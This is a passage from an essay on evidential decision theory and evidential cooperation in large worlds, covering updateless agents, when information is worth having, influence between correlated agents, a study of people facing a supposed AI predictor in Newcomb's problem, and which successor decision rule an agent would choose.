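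Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle: a rational agent will make her act *depend* on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. Doing the same thing whatever the answer is counts as a trivial kind of dependence. Suppose you could program a machine to choose for you in Newcomb's problem after it reads the contents of the boxes. You would lose nothing by having the extra programs available, because you could still pick "take one box whatever you find". If you are an updateful EDT agent, looking for yourself removes that option, because you will take both boxes once you see what is there. An updateless agent can see the million and still take one box.

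CDT agents can have this problem too. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Someone hands you a note that names the winning box and is 90 percent reliable. You can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it. A CDT agent therefore refuses to read a free and fairly reliable note, and this problem also depends on the presence of a predictor.

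### Does EDT manage the news?

Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. They point out that functional decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what would follow if your decision procedure gave that output, also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. They also put little weight on the EDT agent who pays not to see the contents. That agent pays a dollar to stop its later self from making a choice it already regards as a mistake, and the payment does stop it.

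The next case is meant to be one where ignorance achieves nothing. John's captors have privately tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes. It is green with 90 percent probability after heads and red with 90 percent probability after tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red, and then his captors erase his memory of the round. He is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

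If John doesn't pay, he is 90 percent confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, his confidence drops to between 50 and 90 percent, because this may be the second round and he may have paid in the first, in which case the light would be red regardless. An EDT agent who cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays, although the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on what he knows. EDT agents in John's position are tortured exactly as often as anyone else, so they can't defend their theory, as they do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that it makes them richer.

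Isaacs and Levinstein consider several replies:

- **What counts as an ostrich.** Arif Ahmed reserves the charge for theories that recommend changing your beliefs directly, say with a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but think that paying for the red light is foolish whatever one calls it.
- **Ratifiability.** Some philosophers require that an act still look best on the supposition that you have decided on it. This would probably stop John from paying, but the requirement sometimes forbids every available act.
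- **Memory loss.** Anyone who regards forgetting as a failure of rationality can give John a twin who is sure to choose as he does.
- **The tickle defence.** John can't make the correlation go away by noticing his own inclinations, because what matters is whether he actually paid.

A more technical reply is that when John sees a red light *now*, he learns only that he sees red at least once. On this view, which philosophers call the Relevance Limiting Thesis, his probability of torture is about 84 percent whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein then change the case so that one light is bright and the other dim, in random order. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so the thesis doesn't apply. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 90 percent if he doesn't pay and about 87 percent if he does.

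The case does seem to count against *updateful* EDT. An updateless John would compare policies before the coin toss, when torture has a probability of one half whatever he plans to do about red lights. Paying can't lower that probability, so he wouldn't pay. The case also has no bearing on cooperation under the no-prediction assumption. If one treats John in each round as a separate agent, the later John sees a light whose colour depends on the earlier John's choice, which the assumption excludes.

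*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, this time over a series of choices. But Weatherson thinks such comparisons show little, because for almost any two theories someone can find a case where one does better on average than the other.

### Reasons to stay ignorant without a predictor

Predictors make it easy to find cases where ignorance pays, but ignorance can also pay without one. Finnveden gives three reasons why an updateful EDT agent might prefer that her later self know less:

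- Her later self, or agents like her who share her values, may use the information in ways that serve those values less well.
- Agents like her with *different* values may also decide to learn, and then do less for her values.
- Other agents may observe that people like her gather information, and respond in ways that are worse for her.

Only the worry about how other agents will respond needs observers, so the no-prediction assumption removes it and leaves the others.

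Finnveden knows of only one plausible way for Alice's later self to disappoint her earlier self. The information might correlate the later Alice with new people, which would give her a reason to benefit them that she didn't have when she decided to learn it.

He thinks the worry about agents with different values is compelling only if Alice's own learning would predictably hurt the agents she is correlated with. Her restraint is evidence of Bob's only if Bob has a similar reason for restraint, which means that he too hopes to influence somebody. That might be Alice, or someone who is trying to influence another person in turn, but the chain must eventually lead back to Alice. Her learning could hurt the others by breaking her correlation with them, so that she no longer bothers to help. It could also make her better at pursuing aims that conflict with theirs, or at escaping a deal she had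 meant to keep.

The remaining danger is that Alice learns too much about her bargaining position. Suppose that in the coin-toss version of the one-dollar game, where only the winner can pay, the toss is over and each player has the result in a sealed envelope. Each can fill in a form that says "pay if I won" before opening the envelope, or open it first. Alice is sure that Bob will do whatever she does. Filling in the form is worth $1 to her on average, as the same policy was before the toss. If they open their envelopes first, the winner has no reason to pay, so she expects nothing. She would therefore pay up to $1 to keep her envelope closed.

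Nobody in this game predicts anyone, and the coin is independent of both players' choices, so the evidence satisfies Finnveden's equation. His preservation result still doesn't help Alice, because it covers only the probability that Bob takes the matching act. It doesn't cover what that act is worth to her, and if Bob lost the toss, he can't benefit her however closely he follows her policy. The envelopes also meet Schwarz's condition that the probability of each result be the same whatever she does. They violate his other condition, that looking make no further difference to outcomes, because if Bob won the toss, Alice gets $3 if both envelopes stayed closed and nothing if both players looked.

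Finnveden concludes that under the no-prediction assumption, updating isn't bad for an updateful EDT agent as long as her correlations don't change and she doesn't learn too much about her bargaining position. He doubts the bargaining problem is very difficult, but doesn't know of a neat algorithm that solves it.

### When other players know what you know

Game theorists have long known that information can hurt a perfectly rational player. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) mentions the simple case of a game with a first-mover advantage, where the second mover does worse by seeing what the first mover did.

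For example, suppose Alice and Bob each make a high or a low claim on some money. If both claim low, they get $2 each. If one claims high and the other low, they get $3 and $1. If both claim high, they get nothing. When neither sees the other's claim, there is an equilibrium in which each claims high half the time and expects $1.50. Now suppose Bob sees Alice's claim before he makes his own, and Alice knows this. She claims high, because his best reply is then to claim low. He gets $1, so being able to see her claim leaves him 50 cents worse off than in that equilibrium.

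Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that this compares the equilibria of two different games. He argues that both situations should be parts of one larger game in which the players have incomplete information. He proves that a player who gets better information, while everyone else's stays the same, can't be worse off at equilibrium.

In the claims game, suppose Bob secretly sees Alice's claim while she goes on claiming high half the time. He claims low when she claims high and high when she claims low, so he expects 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $3 = $2. He can't do worse than before, because he could ignore what he saw. He did worse in the open version because Alice knew he would see her claim and changed her behaviour.

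So when players choose independently, free information can't hurt a player who learns it in secret. Secrecy doesn't give the same protection to agents who are correlated through similarity. Even if nobody ever finds out that Alice opened her envelope, she can lose the dollar she expected to gain, because her opening it is evidence that Bob has opened his.

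## Whom to help and what evidence to seek

If Carol joins Alice and Bob, Alice must also choose between helping Bob and helping Carol. Under the no-prediction assumption, she does best by helping the person who can influence her, even if she can't influence that person.

### Three people with two buttons each

Finnveden gives Alice, Bob and Carol two buttons each. Pressing one costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the other players, and each player may press both. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. All the influences in the opposite direction are zero. (Finnveden's list of values gives Alice's influence on Carol as both 0.5 and 0, so the figures here follow his description in words.)

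What Alice should do depends on which of Bob's acts is analogous to each of hers. Each player can influence one of the other two and be influenced by the other. If Alice helps Carol, who can influence her, Bob's analogous action is to help Alice, who can influence him. If Alice helps Bob, whom she can influence, his analogous action is to help Carol, whom he can influence.

| Alice sends $3 to | She pays | Bob's analogous action | Expected return to Alice | Net |
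|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | $1 | Send $3 to Alice | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Bob | $1 | Send $3 to Carol | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Both | $2 | Send $3 to each | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | −$0.50 |

So Alice helps Carol. By the same reasoning, Carol helps Bob and Bob helps Alice, so the money travels around the circle in the opposite direction to the influence. If all three pay, each ends up $2 better off.

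The result depends on matching acts by role. If Alice's helping Carol were evidence that Bob would help Carol too, Alice would lose her dollar. But if the players think in terms of who can influence whom, Alice can reason that she wants Bob's help and can influence him, so she wants him to help people who can influence him. She makes this more likely by helping people who can influence her. Finnveden borrows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's image of doing the dance that you want the people you can influence to be doing.

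*Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* makes a similar point about who can *benefit* whom. Agent X may have reason to help Y even if X is certain Y can't return the favour, because other agents who stand in a similar relation to Y, and think about it as X does, may then be more likely to help X.

Finnveden thinks this works only if the chain of influence forms a loop, which may contain just two people, or goes on forever. If Carol couldn't influence anyone, she would have no reason to help, so Bob couldn't hope to get anything from her by helping, and Alice couldn't hope to get anything from Bob.

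### Deals between two people

With only two people, each has to influence the other. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden derives the condition for a deal when one party can adjust how much to send. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to send Bob $3, and Bob can pay *k* dollars to send Alice 3*k* dollars, for any *k* he chooses.

- Alice gains if 3*k* × d(B|A) is greater than 1.
- Bob gains if 3 × d(A|B) is greater than *k*.
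- Some value of *k* satisfies both conditions if and only if 9 × d(B|A) × d(A|B) is greater than 1.

For example, if Alice's influence is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.2, Bob wouldn't pay a full dollar, because he would expect only $0.60 in return. But if he pays $0.50 to send $1.50, he expects to gain $0.10 and Alice expects to gain $0.35. So the person with less influence can still join a deal by giving less.

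If either influence is zero, the product is zero and no terms will work. In the circle of three, the same derivation multiplies the three influences that run in one direction, and the zeros in the other direction don't enter the product. The condition becomes 27 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 > 1, which holds because the left side is 3.375.

### What is worth finding out

An influence of 0.5 might mean that Alice doesn't know whether her choice settles Bob's completely or has no bearing on it. Finnveden adds three buttons that resolve such questions for $0.10 each. Button *a* reveals whether Alice has complete influence over Bob or none, according to her own prior. Button *b* does the same for Bob's influence over Carol, and button *c* for Carol's influence over Alice. Each answer is equally likely to be "complete" or "none", and the three answers are independent.

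Every player can press any of these buttons. Before doing so, each commits to a policy that fixes which buttons to press and whom to pay after each possible result. Alice's main options are:

- Always pay Carol. This is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, as before.
- Press *a*, and pay Carol only if Alice can influence Bob. The button costs $0.10 and the payments average $0.50. Bob's analogous policy is to press *b* and pay Alice only if he can influence Carol. Alice's influence therefore brings her $3 only if *a* and *b* both come up "complete", which is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. Her net gain is $0.15.
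- Press *c*, and pay Carol only if Carol can influence Alice. The costs again come to $0.60. Bob's analogous policy is to press *a* and pay Alice only if she can influence him. In every case where her policy affects his, he finds this out and pays. That is worth 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, for a net gain of $0.90.

Alice should therefore investigate Carol's influence over her and ignore her own influence over Bob. Even if button *a* were free, acting on its result would be worth only $0.25, half as much as paying Carol without checking. Button *c* is worth buying at any price below $0.50. If Alice makes both checks and pays only when both results are favourable, her gain falls from $0.90 to $0.30.

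The difference comes from what Bob does when he follows the analogous policy. If Alice makes her help depend on her own influence, Bob makes his depend on whether he can influence Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. But if she makes her help depend on Carol's influence over her, Bob withholds only help that Alice couldn't have affected anyway.

Finnveden speculates that this also applies to larger cases. If several people might be able to influence you, you should look into whether each of them can, and give priority to the ones who can. Weak evidence should slightly raise or lower the threshold for helping someone. He calls the conclusion "quite wild", because it seems to imply that you should settle on a first impression of whom you can influence and never think about it again. He doubts that this is right in spirit, but says he is still puzzled.

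### What the buttons could stand for

Pressing a button might represent ordinary research into whether Bob's algorithm resembles Alice's. Finnveden also considers a case in which Alice already has all the information about both algorithms that she will ever get, but is unsure what conditional probabilities to draw from it. Pressing the button would then represent thinking the matter through, and its result would be the conclusion she reaches.

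This kind of doubt is hard to fit into standard probability theory, which assumes that you know everything that follows from your beliefs. Unlike an ordinary button, reflection also carries the risk that Alice's choice will stop being evidence about Bob's, because if she thinks about his algorithm for long enough, she may work out what he will do. Finnveden therefore specifies that the reflection must not include anything that would predictably reduce her influence.

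The policies above also assume that the players can commit themselves in advance. Finnveden argues that an updateful Alice, who instead makes her next decision afresh, wants evidence about Carol only if it bears on Carol's influence over both her present choice and her later one. Her later self will have no reason to act on evidence that bears only on the present choice, and her present self doesn't want her later self to act on evidence that bears only on the later choice.

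### A market in favours

Finnveden compares these results to a market where people trade goods on credit and must clear their debts before they leave. Alice's goods go to whoever will pay most for them, which depends on how much each person wants them and what that person has to sell. Since all debts must be cleared, nobody can only buy or only sell, just as nobody can benefit from a chain of influence that doesn't lead back to them.

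In this analogy, Alice's influence over Bob corresponds to how much she values Bob's goods. The more she values them, the more they are worth in the market, which increases Bob's bargaining power. Investigating how much people value various goods benefits the group by helping each item reach the person who wants it most, but it also shifts bargaining power from some people to others. On average, this shift makes no difference to risk-neutral people and hurts risk-averse people.

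Alice needs to know who values her goods because she has to decide where they go. It's less important for her to know how much she values Bob's goods, as long as Bob knows. This matches her interest in button *c* and her indifference to button *a*. Finnveden suggests that it might be best for everyone to fix their bargaining power according to current beliefs before investigating, but he hasn't shown that this is optimal.

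### Can influence run in only one direction?

The case of three people relies on one-way influence, and there is a simple mathematical objection to that. Suppose Alice and Bob share a single set of probabilities for what both of them will do. Let *r* be the probability that Alice pays, *s* the probability that Bob pays, and *v* the probability that both pay minus *rs*. This last quantity is the covariance of their choices. From the definition of conditional probability,

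d(B|A) = *v* / [*r*(1 − *r*)] and d(A|B) = *v* / [*s*(1 − *s*)].

As long as neither choice is certain, each influence is zero if and only if *v* is zero. *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019), which concerns agents who hold ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, notes that some kinds of relevance can be asymmetric but covariation is symmetric.

The two influences can still differ in size. Suppose Alice is equally likely to pay or keep, and Bob pays 40 percent of the time if she pays and never if she keeps. Her influence on him is 0.4. If Bob pays, Alice has certainly paid, and if he keeps, the probability that she has paid is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so his influence on her is 0.625. The product of the two influences, here 0.25, is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. With a shared prior, then, the condition for a deal between two people who each send $3 per dollar is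 a correlation coefficient greater than one third.

For only one player's influence to be zero, the players must have different information or different priors. Different information alone is enough. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides whether Alice and Bob share a type. If only Bob learns that they don't, his influence on Alice falls to 0, while Alice still estimates her influence on him at 0.32.

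But that asymmetry gives Bob no reason to help Alice. If he follows Finnveden's advice and updates her prior on what he has learned, he finds that she has no influence on him either. More generally, two people who start from the same prior and update on the same evidence end up with the same probabilities, and then their influence on each other is zero in both directions if it is zero in one. A shared prior also couldn't produce the example with buttons *a*, *b* and *c*. If *a* comes up "complete", Alice's influence on Bob is 1 while his on her is still 0, and no single set of probabilities allows both.

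### A circle in which everyone sees a neighbour's choice

Finnveden gives a natural example of one-way influence, but it breaks the no-prediction assumption. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, with Carol on Alice's right and Bob on her left. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each player hears whether the person on their right has paid. Somebody has to go first, so one randomly chosen player gets a report decided by a coin toss, and nobody can tell whether their own report is real.

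If Alice hears that Carol paid, her own choice gives her little further evidence about Carol's. It is still good evidence about Bob's, because she has heard nothing about him. Since only Bob can send her money, she pays Carol in the hope that Bob will pay her, regardless of how much influence she has over Carol.

One report in three is random, which weakens the asymmetry. A report in this circle is right with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Suppose that without the report Alice would be 90 percent confident that Carol's choice matches hers, and that the report is evidence only about Carol's choice. Her influence on Carol then falls only from 0.8 to about 0.62. In a circle of 30 people, where 59 reports in 60 are right, it falls to about 0.13. Finnveden also suggests enlarging the circle for this reason.

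Another complication is that people who hear different reports are in different positions. If Alice pays after hearing that Carol kept her dollar, Bob will hear that Alice paid, so his situation won't quite match hers. Finnveden thinks Alice should probably pay regardless of what she hears. The argument "If I pay, the person on my left is more likely to pay" is equally good after either report, which suggests the two situations are similar enough.

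Each player in this circle observes something that correlates with another player's choice, usually the choice itself. The example shows that reasonable people can have one-way influence, but it doesn't show that they can when the no-prediction assumption holds.

### Disagreements that nothing settles

Finnveden responds to the symmetry objection by suggesting that people may hold different beliefs about correlation. If there is no objective fact about how closely two choices are linked, only agents with their own probabilities, he sees no clear reason to expect symmetry. Correlations with strangers are odd things to have beliefs about, and different people may rely on different heuristics and intuitions. He concedes that strong constraints on such beliefs could still often make them symmetric.

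Experience seems unlikely to remove the disagreement. Alice's influence depends on a conditional probability for each of her acts, but she performs only one. If she pays, she may eventually find out what Bob did, but she never finds out what he would have done if she had kept her dollar. So two people could agree about everything that ever happens and still disagree about d.

However, Finnveden's results also require that the correlations come from a belief in similar algorithms, and Alice's algorithm resembles Bob's as much as his resembles hers. If Alice has influence over Bob but Bob has none over Alice, they must disagree about how similar they are or what follows from their similarity. This could happen, but the three-person result would then be about agents with lasting disagreements, and such agents also have other opportunities.

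Treutlein avoids these complications by assuming a common prior in his game-theoretic model of ECL, and leaves relaxing that assumption to future work. Agents in his model can still form different beliefs about who else exists, because each learns its own values and circumstances. He finds that these differences can reduce the gains from cooperation. For instance, an agent who thinks that nearly everyone else shares its values sees little to gain from a deal with those who don't.

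### When both players are in the same position

The unusual advice about evidence no longer applies when two people have the same beliefs and the same options. Finnveden returns to Alice and Bob's one-dollar game. A test will show whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1, and both think the two results are equally likely.

If the result is 0.5, paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If it is 0.1, paying is worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70.

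- Paying without the test is worth 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $0.70 = −$0.10.
- Taking the test, and paying only if the influence is 0.5, is worth 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25, less the cost of the test.

Without the test, Alice would keep her dollar and gain nothing, so she should buy the test at any price below $0.25. If she were 90 percent confident that the influence was 0.5, paying without the test would be worth $0.38, and the test would add only the $0.07 it would save her on average. The test is most valuable, at about $0.29, when her confidence is 7/12 and she is indifferent between paying and keeping the dollar. Finnveden reaches the same general conclusion, that agents in symmetric positions will always pay for sufficiently cheap evidence that could change whether the deal is worthwhile.

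The reasoning here is the same as for ignoring button *a*, though the advice looks like the opposite. In the circle of three, checking her own influence hurt Alice because it led Bob to check something unrelated. Here, the same test reveals both Alice's influence on Bob and Bob's on Alice. When she finds that her influence is high, Bob finds that his is too, so they pay in the same circumstances.

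The two can also start out disagreeing about what the test will show. Suppose Alice thinks the chance that it will show 0.5 is only 10 percent, while Bob still thinks it is 50 percent. Before subtracting the cost, testing first is worth 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05 to Alice and $0.25 to Bob. Both will take the test if it costs less than $0.05, but Alice won't if it costs $0.10. Finnveden points out that in such cases it would probably be a mistake to treat her pressing the button as analogous to Bob's, because only one of them has a good reason to press it.

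### Betting on the result

When Alice and Bob have different priors, they may both expect to do better by paying in different circumstances than by paying in the same ones. Suppose Alice pays if the test shows 0.5 and Bob pays if it shows 0.1, and they count these as analogous actions. Then if one of them adopts their half of the plan, that is evidence that the other adopts theirs.

Alice now expects to pay 0.1 × $1 = $0.10 and to receive 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 = $0.27, because she is 90 percent confident that the test will show 0.1, in which case she has an influence of 0.1 on whether Bob has adopted his half. Her expected gain is $0.17, compared with $0.05 under the ordinary arrangement. Bob expects to pay 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 and to receive 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $0.75, so his expected gain is $0.25, the same as under the ordinary arrangement. If he thought the chance of a 0.5 result was 60 percent, he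 would expect to gain $0.50 under the new arrangement and $0.30 under the ordinary one, so both would prefer the new one.

This is a bet in which each of them promises to pay if the result is the one they consider less likely. After the test, only one of them pays and loses $1, while the other gains $3. Under the ordinary arrangement, both would have gained $2 if the test showed 0.5, and neither would have lost more than the cost of the test if it showed 0.1.

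Finnveden doesn't regard this as a special problem for evidential cooperation. People can bet on anything, and those with bad beliefs and a taste for betting lose money. He also thinks such bets require different priors, not just different evidence. According to Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that they disagree about how likely something is. If Alice and Bob had started from the same prior, Bob's willingness to accept her bet should have made her reconsider.

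The no-prediction assumption doesn't rule out these bets, since neither person's choice has any bearing on the test's result. And the disagreements that allow lasting one-way influence are also disagreements about priors. So if three people were in the position of Alice, Bob and Carol with their buttons, they might have a better deal available than helping those who can influence them.

### When Bob is a forecaster

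Finnveden limits his advice about evidence to cases where the no-prediction assumption holds, and notes that in Newcomb's problem you probably do care whether the predictor is accurate. A small change to the circle of three shows why. Suppose Bob forecasts whether Alice will pay Carol, instead of reasoning like Alice, and always sends Alice $3 if he forecasts that she will. Button *a* now reveals whether his forecasts are perfect or unrelated to what she does.

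- If Alice always pays Carol, she gains $0.50, as before.
- If she presses *a* and pays only when Bob's forecasts are perfect, her costs are still $0.60. Whenever they are perfect, he forecasts her payment and rewards it, which is worth 0.5 × $3 = $1.50. Her gain is $0.90.
- If she presses *c* and pays only when Carol can influence her, Bob's forecasts are perfect half the time, and in half of those cases he correctly forecasts that she won't pay. Her return is 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and her gain is $0.15.

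The two buttons have swapped values. When Bob was similar to Alice, he imitated her whole policy, including the conditions she placed on helping. If Bob is instead a forecaster, he responds only to what she does, so she can check whether he forecasts well without causing him to withhold help for irrelevant reasons.

Whom Alice should help also changes. If Bob rewards people he expects to help *him*, Alice gains $0.50 by paying Bob, whom she can influence, and loses $1 by paying Carol. When the other agents are predictors, Alice has to find out which acts they reward. Only similarity gives her a general reason to help people who can influence her.

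*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a collection of objections and replies, raises a similar puzzle. In "classic" acausal trade, you usually want to verify that the other agent is cooperating and to learn a lot about it, whereas in ECL you don't need to verify anything, and learning a lot may even be harmful. The paper suggests that the difference may depend on what you are learning. The exchange of values between the two buttons supports this explanation. Evidence about how well Bob predicts Alice is useful, but evidence about what he has already predicted can take away her reason to pay, as with the contents of Newcomb's opaque box.

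You can calculate how much the useful kind of evidence is worth. Suppose the small prize in Newcomb's problem is $1 and the large one is $3, and an EDT agent thinks the predictor is equally likely to be 95 percent accurate or no better than a coin toss. If the agent can't find out which, it takes one box and expects 0.5 × $2.85 + 0.5 × $1.50 = $2.175. If it can, it takes one box from the good predictor and both from the bad one, and expects 0.5 × $2.85 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $2.675. The information is worth $0.50, because half the time it lets the agent take the extra $1 without lowering its chance of getting the large prize.

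### People facing an AI predictor

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people a Newcomb problem with these prizes and did not tell them how accurate the predictor was. The four online studies had 1,305 participants in total. In the basic task, Box A held the $1 and Box B the possible $3, and participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice. No AI actually made any predictions.

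In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. A second study of 601 people found a larger gap. In that study, 45 percent took only Box B with the supposed AI, and 42 percent did when they had first chatted with a bot that claimed to be getting to know them, compared with 15 percent with a random generator. Across both studies, the odds of taking only Box B were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

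These people's beliefs about the AI don't fit well with the idea that they were following EDT. With prizes of $1 and $3, an EDT agent takes one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above two thirds. Participants in the second study estimated, on average, that the AI would match their choice in about 62 of 100 attempts. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14. Some participants will have given higher estimates, but those who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both.

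Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they tied their final act to the act they had expected to take. A person who sees no such tie can believe that the AI has predicted her leaning and still take both boxes. A model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential one. Since each person in the second study chose only once, the model had to use a single value for the strength of this tie in each condition, so it couldn't be used to test whether the tie explains why some people took one box and others took both.

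The participants gave mixed explanations for their choices. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the way to get the most money was to commit to Box B. Others said they had guessed that the AI would expect them to play safe, so they did the opposite. That isn't evidential reasoning, and it isn't a good plan either, because Box B would have been empty if the AI had expected them to take both boxes.

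A third study gave 303 people three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to make you an offer, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere, and you must decide whether to accept another interview. Across the three situations, people gave up the extra option in 27 percent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37 percent when human experts had, and 11 percent when there was no prediction. The effect therefore isn't specific to AI, although no money depended on these answers.

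None of the studies let participants buy information about the predictor, so they don't show what people would pay for it. The fourth study came closest, because its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the outcome after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted one box, so Box B was always full, and the share of people taking only that box stayed about the same. For the other half, it always predicted two, so Box B was always empty, and the share fell to 31 percent by the last round.

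This feedback was poor evidence about influence. Against the AI that always predicted one box, a participant who took only Box B in every round saw five correct predictions and won $3 each time, just as she would have with a perfect predictor. She could have discovered the difference only by taking both boxes at least once, which would have won her $4.

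## What kind of successor an agent would choose

For the policies in the game with buttons *a*, *b* and *c*, we assumed that Alice could commit herself before she learned anything. She could do that by handing the later decision to a *successor*, which might be a machine, a trustee, or Alice herself with a new way of making decisions. Decision theorists use *son-of-EDT* to mean the decision rule that an EDT agent would choose for its successor, and *son-of-CDT* to mean the rule that a CDT agent would choose.

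Finnveden argues that under the no-prediction assumption, an EDT agent would want a successor that helps the people the agent was correlated with at the time of the handover, whoever the successor itself resembles. On this view, the agent would not pass on EDT, even in an updateless form.

### Whose choice is the evidence?

Suppose Alice picks a successor on Monday. On Tuesday the successor learns some fact, *e*, and then decides whether to pay. Alice's choice on Monday and the successor's choice on Tuesday may both be evidence about what Bob does, but not to the same degree. The strength of either link can be worked out from Alice's prior alone or from her prior with *e* added. That makes four measures of influence, and the decision rules differ in which of them they use:

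| | Prior alone | Prior with *e* added |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's choice on Monday** | Updateful EDT on Monday | Son-of-EDT |
| **The successor's choice on Tuesday** | Updateless EDT | Updateful EDT on Tuesday |

An updateful EDT agent considers what its present choice is evidence for, given its present beliefs. Both the choice and the beliefs change between Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday, son-of-EDT uses *e* to judge how much influence Alice had on Monday, when she chose her successor. Updateless EDT can also react to *e*, because its policy can specify a different act for each result. Unlike son-of-EDT, it treats the successor's choice, rather than Alice's, as the evidence about Bob.

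Suppose Alice chooses her successor on Monday and thinks there is an even chance that she and Bob had the same teacher. If they did, her choice of successor has an influence of 0.8 on his, and otherwise it has none. Her successor will be a standard machine. A stranger, Carol, happens to use the same model, so her machine and Alice's nearly always act alike, but Alice can infer nothing about Carol's choice from her own. On Tuesday, Alice's machine can look up the teacher in a school register, and it can pay $1 to send $3 to Bob, to Carol or to both.

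If the machine follows EDT in either form, it pays Carol, because paying is evidence that Carol's machine pays Alice. If it follows son-of-EDT, it gives Carol nothing and checks the register to decide whether to pay Bob. A machine that always pays Bob is worth 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 more to Alice than one that never pays. A machine that pays him only if he and Alice shared a teacher is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × $3 − $1) = $0.70 more than one that never pays, provided that Bob's analogous choice is a machine that makes the same check.

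The successor has to leave out what Alice chose, as in the earlier estimates of influence, even though it will usually know her choice because it exists as a result of it. Where influence runs in only one direction, the successor should look for people who could influence Alice on Monday, as in the circle of three.

### Successors that can't see each other

Finnveden supports his claim with a single worked example. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other's parent $10. One kind of successor always keeps its dollar. The other kind follows updateless EDT, using its parent's prior and caring only about its parent's money. Alice is nearly certain that her updateless successor and Bob's would act alike, but she regards her own choice of successor as no evidence about his and thinks he is equally likely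 to choose either kind. Nobody observes anything about anyone else's choice.

If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it calculates that paying costs $1 and brings in $10 if Bob has deployed its counterpart, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. If it keeps its dollar, Bob's agent probably will too, so it expects to gain about nothing. It therefore pays, and Alice expects to gain $4.

Now suppose Alice deploys the agent that always keeps its dollar. There is still a 50% chance that Bob has deployed an updateless agent. That agent pays if Bob thought the chance of it meeting its counterpart was more than about one in ten, in which case Alice expects 0.5 × $10 = $5. She is a dollar better off, so if she follows EDT, she deploys this agent.

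The updateless agent is right to pay by its own standards, because its paying is evidence that Bob's agent pays too. But Alice is choosing only whether to send an updateless agent, and whether Bob's agent pays doesn't depend on that choice. If both parents reason this way, they get nothing, whereas two updateless agents would have brought them $9 each, so the choice of successor is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

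### How far the example goes

Finnveden only *suspects* that this generalises, but part of the general claim is easy to prove. Let *r* be the probability that Bob's successor pays, and let *c* be the probability that Alice's does. If nobody can observe Alice's choice and it is no evidence about Bob's, *r* is the same whatever she builds. She expects 10*r* − *c* dollars, which is highest when *c* is zero. This holds for every possible successor, not only the two on offer. A parent with no influence over anyone will therefore rank successors as a CDT agent would, by what each one causes.

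When the parent does have influence, the result changes as Finnveden predicts. Suppose that updateless agents pay, and that Alice's deploying one raises the probability that Bob deploys one by *D*. Deploying one is then better for her by 10*D* − 1 dollars, so she should do it if *D* is above 0.1. This condition doesn't depend on the correlation between the two successors.

A successor that considers only its own correlations can also refuse to pay when its builder would want it to. Suppose Alice and Bob are near-copies who make the same choice 90 percent of the time, but their machines are designed so differently that neither machine's decision is evidence about the other's. If Alice builds a machine that always pays, she expects 0.9 × $10 − $1 = $8. If she builds one that never pays, she expects 0.1 × $10 = $1. A machine running EDT would keep its dollar because it has no influence on Bob's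 machine, so Alice wouldn't want to build one.

These cases support the claim for two parties whose influence is known. They don't show how a successor should weigh many people with different values and degrees of influence, or how it should work out how much influence its parent had. Finnveden isn't sure what the exact algorithm would look like, and the proof behind his rule about what to update on has the gaps described earlier.

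It is also unclear how often parents and successors would have different correlations. The example needs two parents who are unlinked and two updateless agents who act almost identically. That could happen if strangers buy their agents from the same manufacturer. But if Alice's successor is Alice a minute later with one rule changed, whatever makes her resemble Bob's successor probably made her resemble Bob too. And if she expects Bob to have followed the same argument for deploying the agent that keeps, her choice is evidence about his. In that case *D* is well above 0.1 and she should deploy the updateless agent.

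### Successors in plain view

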